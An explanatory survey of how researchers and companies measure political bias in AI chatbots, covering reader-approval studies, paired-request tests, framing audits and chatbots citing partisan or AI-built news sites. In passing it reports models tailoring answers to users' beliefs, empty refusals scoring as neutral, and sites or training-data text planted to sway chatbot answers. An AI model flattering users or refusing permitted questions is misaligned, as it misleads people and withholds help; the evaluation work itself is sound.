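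### Twenty issues and 1,600 answers

Stray and colleagues chose 20 American policy disputes that depend on values, including abortion, gun control and a $15 federal minimum wage. On each issue, they assigned participants to a side based on their answer to a common polling question, not their party membership. This was sensible because most participants took liberal positions on some issues and conservative ones on others.

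The prompts came from Reddit. Each issue had ten, ranging from neutral questions to heavily loaded ones on either side. One prompt about wages was "How does raising minimum wage to $15 an hour benefit anyone?" Five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick) answered all 200 prompts in about 150 words each, with no instruction about which side to take. GPT-5.4 also wrote three more answers to each prompt: a case for the policy, a case against it, and a balanced answer. The balanced answer had a short opening, a paragraph of equal length for each side, and a closing remark on the trade-offs. Each prompt therefore had eight answers, for a total of 1,600.

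The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans, who each read four answers without knowing which model had written them. The participants rated their agreement with seven statements about each answer or the AI behind it, giving 208,152 ratings in total. The main statement was "I approve of this AI response". Strong disagreement counted as 0, a neutral rating as 0.5, "agree" as 0.75 and strong agreement as 1. A score of 0.68 therefore means that the average rating was a little below "agree", not that 68 percent of people approved.

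Only about 19 people rated each answer, too few to compare two sides reliably. Stray and colleagues therefore pooled the ten prompts on each issue, so their results apply to kinds of answer rather than to individual answers.

### What the two sides approved of

These are the average scores across the 20 issues.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Result on these averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
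| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | On the frontier, gap 0.01 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | On the frontier, gap 0.06 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | On the frontier, gap 0.12 |
| GPT, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | On the frontier, gap 0.26 |
| GPT, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | On the frontier, gap 0.28 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | Ruled out: both sides prefer the balanced answer |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | Ruled out: both sides prefer Claude's default |
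| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | Ruled out: both sides prefer GPT's default |

The gap between conservatives' and liberals' approval is the same for Grok's default answer as for the balanced answer, so a test of equality alone couldn't separate them. Grok's answer fails the first step because both groups' approval is 0.08 higher for the balanced one. GPT's default answer passes that step because liberals like it more than the balanced answer, but its gap is far larger.

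Averaging also partly explains Grok's small gap. Its answers pleased liberals more on abortion and universal basic income, and conservatives more on deportation and taxing the wealthy, so the differences cancelled out.

When Stray and colleagues chose the best answer separately for each issue, the balanced answer won on 12 of the 20, and the default answers from Gemini and GPT won on three each. Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, though giving each side equal paragraphs didn't guarantee this result. If conservatives had marked every answer 0.1 lower because they distrusted AI, the balanced answer would have scored 0.58 with them and 0.69 with the other side, and the rule would have required a text that favoured conservatives more. The hostile media effect could distort the scores in the same way if it were stronger on one side.

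Among both liberals and conservatives, approval averaged less than 10 percent lower for a balanced answer than for one that took their side. But conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14 percent on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to readers who objected to seeing the other side at all. One participant wrote of a balanced answer on school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Agreement with the statement that the answer was fair fell by an average of 2 percent or less, so many people seem to have thought a balanced answer fair even though they would have preferred another. That statement is closer to the question Stray first proposed, and a company that cares more about fairness than popularity should probably use it.

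On average, liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model except Grok. But conservatives approved more of most models' answers on school vouchers and on legal protection for hate speech. Answers to loaded prompts got lower approval than answers to neutral ones, so tests that use only carefully worded survey questions may overstate how well models do with real users.

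### Perceived slant

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead asked people whether an answer favoured one party. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations, comparing anonymous answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that participants saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven. Participants saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the least, with a perceived slant about four times as large for OpenAI's as for Google's.

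People judged one answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba to be left-leaning. The answer said the United States should abolish the death penalty and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and better.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round of tests in which Grok had become the most left-slanted of the major models. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Grok's nearly equal approval scores, because the two teams tested different versions of Grok, and people can think an answer leans left without liking it any more for that.

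Perceived slant is easy to understand, but it sets a low standard. A model that refuses to discuss the death penalty favours neither party, so it could get a perfect score while telling the user nothing. The refusal would fail the test of maximum equal approval if both sides preferred another answer. The slant study also sorted people by party, whereas Stray and colleagues sorted them by their position on each issue.

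### Coverage of reasonable views

A third measure asks how many of the reasonable views an answer includes. The "Overton window" is the range of views that people treat as acceptable in public debate. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) used the term for the set of all reasonable answers to a question, and called a model Overton-pluralistic if it gives them all. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this into a score:

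Coverage = number of viewpoints whose holders feel represented / number of viewpoints

The OvertonScore is a model's average coverage of viewpoints over many questions. To find the viewpoints, the researchers had 1,208 Americans write their opinions on some of 60 questions and vote on one another's statements. A program then grouped people who had voted alike. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well answers from eight models represented their perspective. An answer covered a viewpoint if that viewpoint's group gave it an average rating of at least 4.

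This method found six viewpoints on gun control. Suppose an answer covers only the call for stricter laws, held by 61 percent of participants, and a mixed position, held by 5 percent. Its coverage is 2/6, or about 0.33. A weighted version, which counts people instead of viewpoints, gives 0.61 + 0.05 = 0.66. Choosing between the two versions is like an editor's choice between giving viewpoints equal space and giving them space in proportion to their support.

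The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. When the researchers counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight had covered it, the score rose to 0.69. This weakens the case for seeking neutrality by consulting a variety of models, because a user who consulted all eight would still have missed nearly a third of the viewpoints. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

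Models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). OpenAI's o4-mini had the best coverage on the political questions, but people in the slant study had judged it the second most slanted model. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a bland centrist answer can look neutral because it leaves out minority views. This is plausible, but with only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

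A model can raise its coverage score just by listing more views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends also measuring validity, the share of the views in an answer that people support. An answer that gave all six views on gun control and six that nobody holds would have a coverage of 1 but a validity of 0.5. Stray and colleagues argue that their measure handles this problem better, since readers can disapprove of a long answer or of what it says for the other side.

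### Flattery and falsehood

People like to hear that they are right, so a test based on approval might reward flattery. The main protection is that both sides rate the same text, since text that flatters one side usually annoys the other. But a model that practised reflective neutrality would send conservatives the conservative case and liberals the liberal one. Based on the averages above, the two groups would approve at 0.74 and 0.75. Those scores are as close together as the balanced answer's, and both are higher, even though every user would get a one-sided answer.

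A company therefore can't use its own customers' satisfaction as the test. It has to show both sides the same answer and also check, for instance with paired requests, that the model doesn't change its answer to suit the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models cover fewer views once a user's belief is known. The Reddit prompts help detect some of this behaviour, because many of them reveal the asker's opinion and people on both sides rated the answers.

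A harder problem is that the rule can select a false answer. For example, one answer might state plainly that the measles vaccine is safe and score 0.9 with most people and 0.2 with sceptics, while another might state that its safety is an open question and score 0.5 with both groups. Both answers are on the frontier, because each scores higher than the other with one group. The rule then selects the false one, because the gap between its scores is zero.

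Stray and colleagues reply that they tested only disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and not disputes about facts, such as whether the climate is changing. They also think that most real controversies involve values, and that disputes about facts are often disputes about which sources to trust. Finally, they expect readers to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers toward accuracy. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this yet.

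Opposing readers can catch a false claim when one side knows what is wrong with it. If an answer said that no minimum wage has ever caused anyone to lose a job, opponents of minimum wages would mark it down. But readers can't object to an error that neither side recognises, and they may object to a fact because it is inconvenient. Hall, who also relies on readers' judgements, accepts that neutrality and truth are different. He recalls that in 2024 Google's Gemini declined to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweets had harmed society more. It seems best to check factual claims against the evidence first, and to use approval only to choose among answers that get them right.

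### More sides and other countries

The study divided every issue into two sides, which hides some disagreements. Someone who wants to keep the minimum wage at $7.25 and someone who wants to abolish it both oppose raising it to $15, so an answer that ignored abolition might still win their side's approval. Researchers could in principle measure imbalance among three or more groups, but they would first have to decide which groups to include.

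Stray and colleagues suggest that if a population of *n* people is to have *k* sides, any like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people should have its view represented. With 1,000 people and four sides, a group needs at least 250 members. The 9 percent of Americans who thought the measles vaccine unsafe would be guaranteed representation only with at least 12 sides, and Stray thought in 2025 that three to five might be the practical limit. Stray also warned that somebody could plant text in a model's training data to make a fringe view look popular. Lena Slachmuijlder, a peacebuilding adviser, adds in *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* that people with better access to developers could have more influence over what counts as neutral.

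Another objection is that equal approval is unfair when one side is much more powerful. Stray and colleagues answer that the weaker side is often a minority, and their rule gives a small group as much say as a large one. But the smaller group is sometimes the more powerful one, since opponents of a tax on the wealthy may be few and rich. They also answer that people often disagree about which side has more power. This answer is stronger, because a company that tried to correct for power would have to take a side in that disagreement.

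The method doesn't depend on American parties, so researchers could use it in any country where they can survey people's positions. But all the participants so far have been Americans, and answers that Americans approve of equally may not suit people elsewhere. In disputes between countries, the result could depend on who is surveyed. Stray cites research in which models gave different answers in Armenian and Azerbaijani when asked which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to. Stray thinks everyone should get the same answer, but to find it by this method, a company would have to survey both Armenians and Azerbaijanis, and even the best answer that both groups approve of equally might get a low score from each.

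## Testing AI answers with paired requests and editorial rules

Stray and colleagues needed 7,434 people to rate 1,600 answers, and a company can't easily organise a survey that large for every new version of a model. Paired requests are easier to run. A tester asks a model to do the same task for opposite sides of a dispute, such as writing one persuasive essay for a $17 minimum wage and another against it, and compares the answers. The model has treated the sides differently if it writes six detailed paragraphs for one and three vague ones for the other, or if it helps one and refuses the other. Marking the answers doesn't require knowing which side is right, so another language model usually does it.

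### The companies' own tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The tasks included essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of answers for "even-handedness", which required both answers to be helpful, similar in depth and supported by similarly strong evidence. It also recorded how often answers mentioned opposing views and how often a model refused.

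Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. GPT-5 got 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick only 66. Models with similar scores could still differ in how often they mentioned opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46 percent of its answers and Grok 4 in 34 percent.

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) had described a test that scored single answers instead of pairs. It covered 100 topics, with five questions on each, worded from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One question about the Mexican border used the phrase "racist border militarization" for American policy, and another described the United States as being invaded. A version of GPT-5 checked each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating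 political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason.

Scores ran from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions affected the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

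OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. Most of ChatGPT's answers had nothing to do with politics, so the share among political answers would be higher. If one answer in a thousand were political, 0.01 percent of all answers would be 10 percent of the political ones.

Both companies were grading their own products. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody should rely on such grades, just as nobody lets a company audit its own accounts. They add that two language models can agree that an answer is balanced when an expert would disagree. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues work with Forum AI, which builds independent tests, so they also have an interest in their conclusion.

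Anthropic's results don't look like simple favouritism, since two competitors scored higher than Claude. GPT-5's marks for even-handedness also matched Claude's 92 percent of the time, whereas human markers in a similar test agreed with each other only 85 percent of the time. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models sometimes applied the standard differently. GPT-5 might pass a pair in which one answer said little more than that the issue was complex, while Claude would fail it. This difference mattered most for Llama 4. Anthropic also tested Claude with its usual system prompt, which includes an instruction to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. That probably helped Claude, although Gemini still came first.

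### Bias that only a comparison reveals

The contrast between GPT-5.5's answers on Christianity and Islam comes from a larger study of what Phan and colleagues call covert political bias. They list 38 devices, in seven categories, that can slant an answer without an explicit opinion.

| Category | How a model might favour a higher minimum wage |
| --- | --- |
| Information selection | It presents the angriest restaurant owner as a typical opponent |
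| Framing and emphasis | It tells one low-paid mother's story but describes employers only in statistics |
| Linguistic manipulation | It writes that a senator who now supports a rise "evolved" and one who now opposes it "flip-flopped" |
| Agency and causality | It credits the minimum wage for a good year and blames the economy for a bad one |
| Sourcing and authority | It calls one side's economist "respected" and the other side's "partisan" |
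| Rhetorical deflection | It answers a claim about job losses by attacking the motives of whoever made it |
| Epistemic double standards | It calls the evidence "complex" only when the evidence favours opponents |

Some of these habits are harmless in a single answer. The evidence on the minimum wage, for example, is complex, so a critic has to show that the model adds this caveat for only one side.

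The list itself isn't entirely neutral. One device, "thumb on the scale", is giving weight to group identity in decisions that "should rest on merit, evidence, or other non-identity factors", such as university admissions. Many supporters of affirmative action would reject that description, so a judge who applied it literally would be taking a side.

Phan and colleagues tested models by pairing 50 topics they associated with the left with 50 they associated with the right, such as socialism with capitalism and Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan. They asked models to explain why each topic was good, bad, right and wrong, using five wordings, which produced 1,000 pairs of requests. One wording was "Argue that socialism is good", and another ended with "Don't hold back!" GPT-5.5 then gave the answers separate scores for consistent framing and consistent helpfulness.

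A model can do well on framing by being equally unhelpful to everyone. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, had the best framing score of any company's model in the study, at 48.6 percent. It also had the worst helpfulness score, at 24.4 percent. Instructions to be even-handed can have a similar effect. When the researchers added Anthropic's public system prompt to Claude Opus 4.7, its framing score rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent and its helpfulness score fell from 64.3 to 52.4 percent, so the average of the two hardly changed.

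A model can also score well on helpfulness by adopting whatever slant the request invites. Phan and colleagues expect such a model to score badly on framing, but it wouldn't necessarily, because a model that argued equally hard for socialism and capitalism would treat them alike. When the researchers told Grok 4.1 Fast to "argue" for a position, it scored 99.5 percent on helpfulness and 71 percent on framing.

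The helpfulness score also measures consistency only indirectly, because the judge marks each answer alone and the researchers average the marks. A model that helped the left fully and the right not at all would score 50 percent, and so would a model that gave everyone half the help they wanted. The researchers need the framing score to tell these models apart.

### Multiplying balance by helpfulness

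Phan and colleagues used both kinds of score to train Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba, on about 1,000 requests. Half asked how good or bad something was, and the model earned rewards for answering them helpfully. The other half simply said "Tell me about" a disputed topic. For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one subtly left-wing answer and one subtly right-wing answer. A judge placed the small model's answer on a five-point scale between the two and also marked its helpfulness. The reward for these requests was:

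reward = balance × helpfulness

An answer in the middle of the scale scored 4 for balance, an answer one step away scored 2, and an answer at either end scored 1. For helpfulness, a substantive answer scored 3, a fence-sitting answer scored 1, and a broken answer scored 0.

| | Broken (0) | Fence-sitting (1) | Substantive (3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Balanced (4)** | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| **Leans one way (2)** | 0 | 2 | 6 |
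| **One-sided (1)** | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The researchers multiplied the two marks, so a balanced but broken answer scores 0, and a substantive, balanced answer scores three times as much as a fence-sitting one. If they had added the marks, the broken answer would have scored 4 + 0 = 4, the same as a substantive but one-sided answer (1 + 3).

After training, the model's framing score rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and its helpfulness score from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. Both scores were higher than those of any company's model in the study. Gemini judged the answers during training and GPT-5.5 marked the final test, so the gains did not come only from learning what Gemini scores highly. The model's score on Anthropic's test also rose, from 82 to 98 percent.

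These are large improvements, but "balanced" here means halfway between two texts that Gemini wrote. If its left-wing texts were strongly slanted and its right-wing texts only mildly, the midpoint would lean left, and the model would learn to lean left too. Phan and colleagues checked that Gemini's two texts usually differed clearly, but when GPT-5.5 wrote the texts instead, more than half the pairs were hard to tell apart. The team hasn't tried texts that people wrote and labelled.

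### Whether socialism and capitalism are parallel

Phan and colleagues treat inconsistency as the sign of bias. In their example, someone who says "I hate cats" isn't necessarily biased against cats, because they may dislike all animals equally. But a consistent person can still describe a cat and a crocodile differently, and in some of the 50 pairs the two items have little in common.

Socialism and capitalism both have admirers and critics, but people use the words for different ranges of things. "Socialism" can mean Soviet central planning or a generous welfare state, while "capitalism" describes nearly every rich country today. Accurate lists of their harms will therefore differ, and a judge could mistake the difference for bias.

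Another pair is systemic racism and rugged individualism. People on the left talk about systemic racism because they think it exists and is bad, but the test includes the request "Tell me how good systemic racism is." A model that refused that request and praised rugged individualism would lose marks, although few people in either party would complain about its answers.

Requests to argue for and against legal abortion make a much better pair, because the two sides give opposite answers to one question. Anthropic's test also uses opposing perspectives on the same topic. Even then, the evidence for the two sides can be unequal, and a test that paired "vaccines are safe" with "vaccines cause autism" would reward false balance.

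Every model answers the same 50 pairs of requests, so comparing models is more informative than looking at the percentages themselves. Badly matched pairs are more dangerous in training, because a developer who pursued a perfect score on them would teach a model to hide real differences between the things it describes.

### Sorting requests before judging answers

An essay arguing only for a $17 minimum wage is a good answer when a user requests such an essay, but a poor one when a user asks whether Congress should raise the minimum wage. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts requests before judging the answers. Forum AI interviewed senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals about how they judge political information, and turned their answers into a flowchart.

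The flowchart first classifies a request, for example as factual, directed, loaded, normative or open-ended. A model should faithfully carry out a directed request, such as one for a speech in favour of the $17 bill. It should correct the premise of a loaded question without overcorrecting. If a user asks "Why do minimum wages destroy jobs?", the model should say that economists disagree, but shouldn't insist that minimum wages are harmless. It should give a balanced answer to a normative question, such as whether Congress should pass the bill. Forum AI keeps the full flowchart private, so outsiders can't check how it treats borderline cases.

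Experts who applied the rules independently mostly agreed about which answers were neutral, scoring 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. They scored only 0.39 on whether individual factual claims were true, and those disagreements were mostly about how strictly to read a claim. For example, one claim said that "most states" openly thought the UN Security Council had a serious legitimacy problem, and experts could reasonably differ over whether the evidence supported "most". The agreement about neutrality shows that experts can apply the rules consistently, but it doesn't show that the rules are right.

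Language models then applied the experts' standards to about 12,500 answers from four models, as they stood on 10 May 2026.

| Model | Answers that passed on neutrality | Answers with no false claim | Neutrality failures with a clear direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 4.9 left for each one right |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 12.7 left for each one right |
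| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 91.1% | 15.5 left for each one right |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 4.2 right for each one left |

The ratios in the last column can make slanted answers seem more common than they are, because they exclude every answer that passed. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's answers failed on neutrality. Even if all of those had a clear direction, only about 24 percent of its answers would lean left. By the same calculation, at most about 24 percent of Grok's answers lean right, though its ratio is much smaller.

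GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model but only the third most neutral, and Claude's rankings were nearly the reverse. This is partly because an answer can be slanted by omission without making a false claim, or treat both sides fairly and still get the date of a law wrong.

The accuracy test is also stricter for long answers, because one false claim is enough to fail. Claude made about 17 checkable claims per answer. If a model makes 17 independent claims and each has a 96 percent chance of being right, the answer will have no errors only about half the time (0.96^17 ≈ 0.50). GPT-5.5 made about 14 claims per answer, and less than 1 percent of them were false.

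Independent testing doesn't remove every conflict of interest. The factual judge used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, so it might share GPT-5.5's mistakes and fail to catch them. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the neutrality of answers, including Claude's. Wilde and colleagues checked both judges against human experts. The neutrality judge did considerably better than the factual judge, which tended to reject claims that experts accepted.

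### Swedish politics

The tests so far concentrate on American politics. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, studied Sweden, which has eight parties in parliament, ahead of its September 2026 election. They took 107 proposals, such as introducing an aviation tax, from popular online questionnaires that match voters with parties. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks and with neutral, positive and negative wording. Six models answered every request:

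107 × 77 × 3 × 6 = 148,302 texts

The researchers then checked whether each text supported the proposal, opposed it or stayed neutral, and compared the results with the parties' positions. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral behaved similarly. ChatGPT's model produced neutral or ambivalent text more often, and Grok differed most from the others on subjects such as migration, crime and gender. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), models explicitly told to argue for or against a proposal mostly did so.

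All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party. But the researchers had made many comparisons, some of which would look striking by chance. After they corrected for this, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. This doesn't prove that the models favour no party. A model could also average out to the middle by supporting the left on climate and the right on crime. Bruinsma and colleagues found that a model's stance depends on the issue and the task, so a voter who asks about only one issue may get a slanted text from a model with a moderate average.

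### Why the rankings differ

The same four companies' models rank differently in these tests than in the study of reader approval. The table's ranking for reader approval runs from the smallest to the largest gap between liberals' and conservatives' average scores for a model's default answers.

| Test | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reader approval | Grok 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
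| Anthropic's test, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
| Framing, Phan and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.3 |
| Helpfulness, Phan and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.3 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Neutrality, Wilde and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.3 |

Only the last three rows compare the same versions. The framing and neutrality tests rank them in the same order, which is some evidence that the two tests measure something similar. But the agreement is fragile, because Gemini and Claude are only about one point apart on each test, and GPT-5.5 dropped below Grok when Gemini, rather than GPT-5.5 itself, judged the framing.

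Much of the disagreement about Grok probably comes from changes in the model. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 47.4 percent on framing, the highest of the recent company models that Phan and colleagues compared, while Grok 4.3 scored 25.2 percent, the lowest. Readers' nearly equal approval of Grok 4.1 therefore doesn't contradict the later version's poor results. When Phan and colleagues repeated Anthropic's test on newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91 percent, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90, and Grok 4.3 scored 53. Grok 4 had scored 96 in Anthropic's run, but that run used xAI's system prompt and a different judge, which may explain some of the drop.

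GPT's results depend more on what each test counts as neutral. The Swedish study checks whether a text takes a stance, and GPT often avoids taking one. The other tests also penalise slanted framing, as in GPT-5.5's answers about Islam and Christianity. The Swedish study also used a different version of GPT and a different language.

Claude's low helpfulness score has a similar explanation. Suppose a user asks for an essay in favour of a $17 minimum wage, and Claude adds a paragraph of opponents' objections, as Anthropic's published instructions require. This wouldn't lower the even-handedness score in Anthropic's test if Claude did the same in an essay against the increase. Phan and colleagues' helpfulness judge would probably deduct marks for hedging, and the rule that a model should faithfully carry out a directed request might count against the added paragraph too. An opponent of the increase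 would probably approve of the essay more with the objections included. A company has to decide whether it cares more about giving users what they asked for or about how the text looks to people on the other side.

Anthropic still evaluates political bias before each launch, and its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) has a section on even-handedness. The outside tests described here cover only models from May 2026 or earlier. Since Grok changed so much between two versions, a "political nutrition label" like the one Fisher and colleagues propose would have to state the model's exact version and be updated with new tests for each release.

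## AI that selects, summarises and personalises political information

Most of those tests give a model a request and judge the text it writes. To answer a question about this week's news, a system also has to look up information, because the model's training ended before the news happened. If a user asks, "What's happening with the $17 minimum wage bill?", the system typically searches the web, picks a few pages from the results and summarises them. It may then adapt the answer to information it has stored about the user.

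Selection, summary and personalisation can each favour a side even if every sentence in the answer is fair. A search for "minimum wage job losses" brings up different pages from a search for "minimum wage poverty". If most of the chosen pages come from supporters of a bill to raise the minimum wage, an accurate summary will favour the bill. A summary of balanced pages can leave out the opponents' main point. And if the system has a record that the user washes dishes in a restaurant, it may begin with the pay rise and mention the lost jobs at the end.

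In a Reuters Institute survey, 10 percent of respondents worldwide used AI chatbots for news, up from 7 percent a year earlier (Advanced Television, *Trust in news hits record low*, 2026). Other people see AI summaries without opening a chatbot. In nine countries, 20 percent of respondents had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news in the past week (Simon, *AI is becoming an information gateway*, 2026).

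### Choosing the sources

In September 2026 analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of seven chatbots in *Politico*. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that the audit's election questions involved twelve partisan sites that look like local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right. Of the 168 answers, 48.2 percent cited at least one such site, and only one answer told the reader that a site was partisan. In 7.7 percent of answers, such a site was the only source named in the text.

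Naming the source doesn't help much here. The Alaska Independent belongs to American Independent Media, and The Alaska Navigator belongs to One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans. The Juneau Independent, which reported who was behind the other two, has no connection with the Alaska Independent. Readers can allow for a source's interests only if they know what those interests are, and few people outside Alaska could tell these three outlets apart by name.

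ChatGPT cited partisan sites most often, in 70.8 percent of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2 percent. The percentages suggest that each chatbot gave 24 answers, so the counts would be 17 for ChatGPT and 7 for Grok. The order of the chatbots in between means little, since Claude differs from Copilot and Perplexity by only one answer.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of the answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9 percent, so readers saw about three times as much of one side. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. The chatbots may therefore have produced this imbalance without favouring the left, like Sanger's publication that prints papers in the proportion in which they arrive.

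The 48.2 percent figure probably overstates how often this happens in ordinary use, because NewsGuard built its questions around these sites. The company also has a commercial interest in the result. It charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and it runs a chatbot that uses only sources it rates as generally reliable.

Some publishers dispute the category too. Columbia Journalism Review quotes the founder of Courier Newsroom, an openly progressive network. After the 2022 elections, she objected to people grouping it with the fake local sites in an earlier NewsGuard study. She had a point in principle, because a site can be partisan without hiding it. A company that blocked every partisan source would face the same argument about who counts as partisan that Wikipedia's editors have had for years. Telling readers who owns a site is less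 drastic and easier to defend.

NPR, which has no ratings business, found similar problems. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) says NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site with 16 stories, all about McCann. The Beacon labels these stories as news articles in its source code, where software can read the label. ChatGPT cited the network that includes the Beacon in 19 answers, about half of those NPR collected. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting these sites, so companies can apparently prevent the problem.

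*Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) reports *The Washington Post*'s tests of the Ballot Brief, a site that one right-wing man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers about the election. ChatGPT cited it in 22 percent of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75 percent. Claude at first relied on nonprofits' voter guides, but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in the *Post*'s second round of tests. One person with a website can therefore reach voters through several companies' products at once, so it is risky to rely on a variety of systems for balance.

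Chatbots don't simply repeat whatever is on the web, though. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots did surprisingly well, although NPR suggested more caution about the AI summaries that some search engines show above their results. A model can in principle read a propaganda site and reject its content, but this is harder when the site makes no false claims and just publishes 16 favourable stories about one candidate.

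### Summarising them

In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, one of the largest international studies of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. They judged 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them.

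| Problem | Share of answers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sourcing | 31% | Perplexity attributed a description of Viktor Orbán's rule to a German news programme, but the cited page didn't contain it |
| Accuracy | 20% | Copilot said that Sweden had not yet joined NATO |
| Missing context | 14% | Copilot cited an article about a debate on China's exports and gave only one of the two opposing views |
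| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | Copilot said NATO membership offers "the best security guarantees in modern history", which was a politician's opinion |
| Editorialising | 6% | Perplexity said that Trump had used a "politically motivated formula" for tariffs, a description missing from both articles it cited |

The 45 percent includes mistakes that favour no side, such as Copilot's about Sweden, so it doesn't measure political slant. The last three problems matter most for neutrality. In the NATO example, the politician's claim would have been acceptable if the answer had attributed it to him. The editorialising figure covers only the 2,221 answers that referred to the broadcasters' own content.

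Leaving out context can give readers the opposite impression of the evidence, even when the numbers come straight from the source. ChatGPT told a Belgian broadcaster that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, or about 11 percent. The source recorded 219 events, but its researchers had enough information to investigate only 29. Climate change had intensified 25 of those, or about 86 percent.

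Conservatives have complained about a subtler kind of omission. Fox News examined ChatGPT's summary of the Senate race in Maine, where the Democrat Graham Platner's old Reddit posts had become an issue. The summary mentioned that Republicans were using the posts in attack ads but left out what Platner had written, and its first source for the controversy was behind a paywall. The sentence about the ads may well have been accurate, but it focused on the Republicans' conduct, and readers who wanted to judge Platner's had to look for the posts themselves.

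The broadcasters' study has some weaknesses. Its questions began by asking the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Most users don't do this, and it may have caused some of the sourcing errors, such as Gemini often crediting a broadcaster without linking to it. The judges also worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for readers. They may have applied the standards differently from one another, since the share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26 percent at one organisation to 67 percent at another.

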